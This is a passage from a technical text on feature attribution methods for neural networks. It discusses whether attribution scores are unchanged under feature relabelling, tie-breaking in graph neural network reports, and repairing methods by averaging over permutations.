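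Gradient SHAP and feature permutation consistently scored below 1. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute this to the methods' random baselines, though some of the shortfall may be sampling noise. In five clothing images chosen to illustrate Gradient SHAP's failures, the similarity ranged from 0.06 to 0.21, even though the network's predictions barely changed.

They also tested an image classifier that was only approximately symmetric, using rotations and reflections of photographs from a different dataset. The average similarity was 0.87 for integrated gradients, 0.85 for DeepLift and 0.81 for Gradient SHAP. Integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros, which rotation doesn't change, so its shortfall comes from the network. During the training of a similar classifier, the predictions stayed almost symmetric while the gradients lost their symmetry.

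This is the main practical difference between their question and functional anonymity. A low score can come from the model or the method if there is no wrapper. A wrapper makes the relabelled model give exactly the same predictions as the original, so an imperfectly symmetric model can't cause a failure.

Their test also covers fewer permutations. A baseline that is bright in the centre and dark at the edges can look the same after every 90-degree rotation and reflection, so it would pass a test limited to those transformations but fail one that shuffles the pixels freely.

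Cosine similarity can also be high when scores change a lot. In the occlusion example at the start of this section, the scores (10, 14, 12) and (4, 20, 21) have a similarity of 0.93, even though feature 1's score falls by more than half and the top-ranked feature changes. The largest difference is therefore worth reporting as well.

A low score can also be a reason to change the model. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026) uses the equivariance of attributions as a training signal, so that an image classifier learns to rely on matching parts of an image before and after a transformation. This doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing model.

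### Equal scores, unequal reports

Xu and colleagues found that a failure can also arise after the scores are computed. They studied graph neural networks, which take a network of connected points as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In 25 of their molecules, two identical groups of atoms could be swapped without changing the molecule. Integrated gradients gave both groups the same total score.

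But people usually see only the highest-scoring bonds, and when bonds tie for the last spot shown, the software has to pick between them. With ten bonds shown, the report included only one of the two groups in 6 of the 25 molecules, and which one depended on the order in which the program stored the bonds. With so few molecules, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%.

Running the program again doesn't reveal that a report depends on the order in which bonds are stored. Always breaking ties by storage order gave a perfect stability score of 1, while choosing at random among equivalent bonds gave 0.80. Relabelling can reveal the dependence, since reordering the list of bonds changed the report for up to 10.6% of symmetric molecules and other graphs, depending on the dataset. A relabelling test should therefore compare the final reports as well as the scores. To repair the failure,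 Xu and colleagues recommend showing all the equivalent bonds together, which added an average of 0.43 bonds per molecule in their tests.

### Repair by averaging

We can make any method that depends only on the function f anonymous by running it on every relabelling, returning the scores to their features and taking the average:

m̄(f, S)(x) = (1/d!) Σ_π m(πf, π⁻¹S)(πx)

Here π⁻¹S is the set of positions that the features in S occupy after the reordering, and the baseline stays fixed. Relabelling the model first only changes the order in which we average the same d! results, so every feature keeps its score.

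For occlusion, reordering the columns under a fixed baseline has the same effect as shuffling the baseline values among the features. In a linear model with weights w_i, each feature receives each baseline value equally often, so its average score is

w_i(x_i − mean of b).

With the baseline (0, 3, 6), every feature is measured against the mean, 3. The scores in the earlier example change from (10, 14, 12) to (7, 14, 21), and feature 3 replaces feature 2 as the highest-scoring feature. The total rises from 36 to 42 because the scores now add up to the prediction minus the average output over all the shuffled baselines, instead of f(x) − f(b).

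For a linear model, a shared baseline of 3 would give the same result, but this doesn't hold when features interact. For x_1x_2 at (2, 2) with the baseline (0, 1), the averaged baseline Shapley scores are (2, 2), while a shared baseline of 0.5 gives (1.875, 1.875).

Averaging over relabellings also repairs weights that depend on column position. With a shared baseline, averaging the rule that adds features in a fixed order gives the Shapley value, because the relabellings run through every order of entry. But averaging doesn't repair Deep SHAP if we use the wrapper, because every relabelling gives the same scores. Applying baseline Shapley to the whole model solves this.

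Scores must be returned to their features before averaging. Crabbé and van der Schaar propose an average that skips this step. It suits explanations that should stay the same under a transformation, such as whether an image contains a certain concept. If a symmetric model's feature scores already moved correctly with the features, applying this average over all permutations would give every feature the same score.

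The full average quickly becomes too expensive. Ten features have 3,628,800 relabellings, and twenty have about 2.4 × 10^18. There are several ways to reduce the cost:

- **Random relabellings:** a sample gives the right scores on average, but any one sample is only approximately anonymous. In the linear example, feature 3's score has a standard error of about 0.73 with 100 relabellings.
- **Cyclic shifts:** for additive models, shifting the columns one place at a time gives the exact average in d runs, because each feature meets each baseline value once. This doesn't generally work when features interact.
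- **Single-feature occlusion:** only one replacement value matters at a time, so trying every baseline value for every feature takes at most d² model outputs, plus the original prediction.

A more serious objection is that one feature's baseline may be meaningless for another. With the loan baseline of (40, 30,000, 5,000), some relabellings replace a borrower's age with 30,000. In a linear model, every feature would be measured against 11,680, which is not a possible age. The scores would be anonymous, but they would be based on a comparison that makes no sense for age.

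Averaging over a smaller set of permutations can avoid implausible replacement values. If a table contains twelve monthly balances and the borrower's age, we can shuffle the baseline values of the balances and leave the age baseline alone. The result is anonymous only for reorderings of the balances, but every replacement value remains plausible for its column. *DAVE* (2026) takes a related approach to image classifiers. It uses small spatial transformations to suppress the parts of an attribution map that don't move with the image, so it doesn't need to shuffle the pixels arbitrarily.
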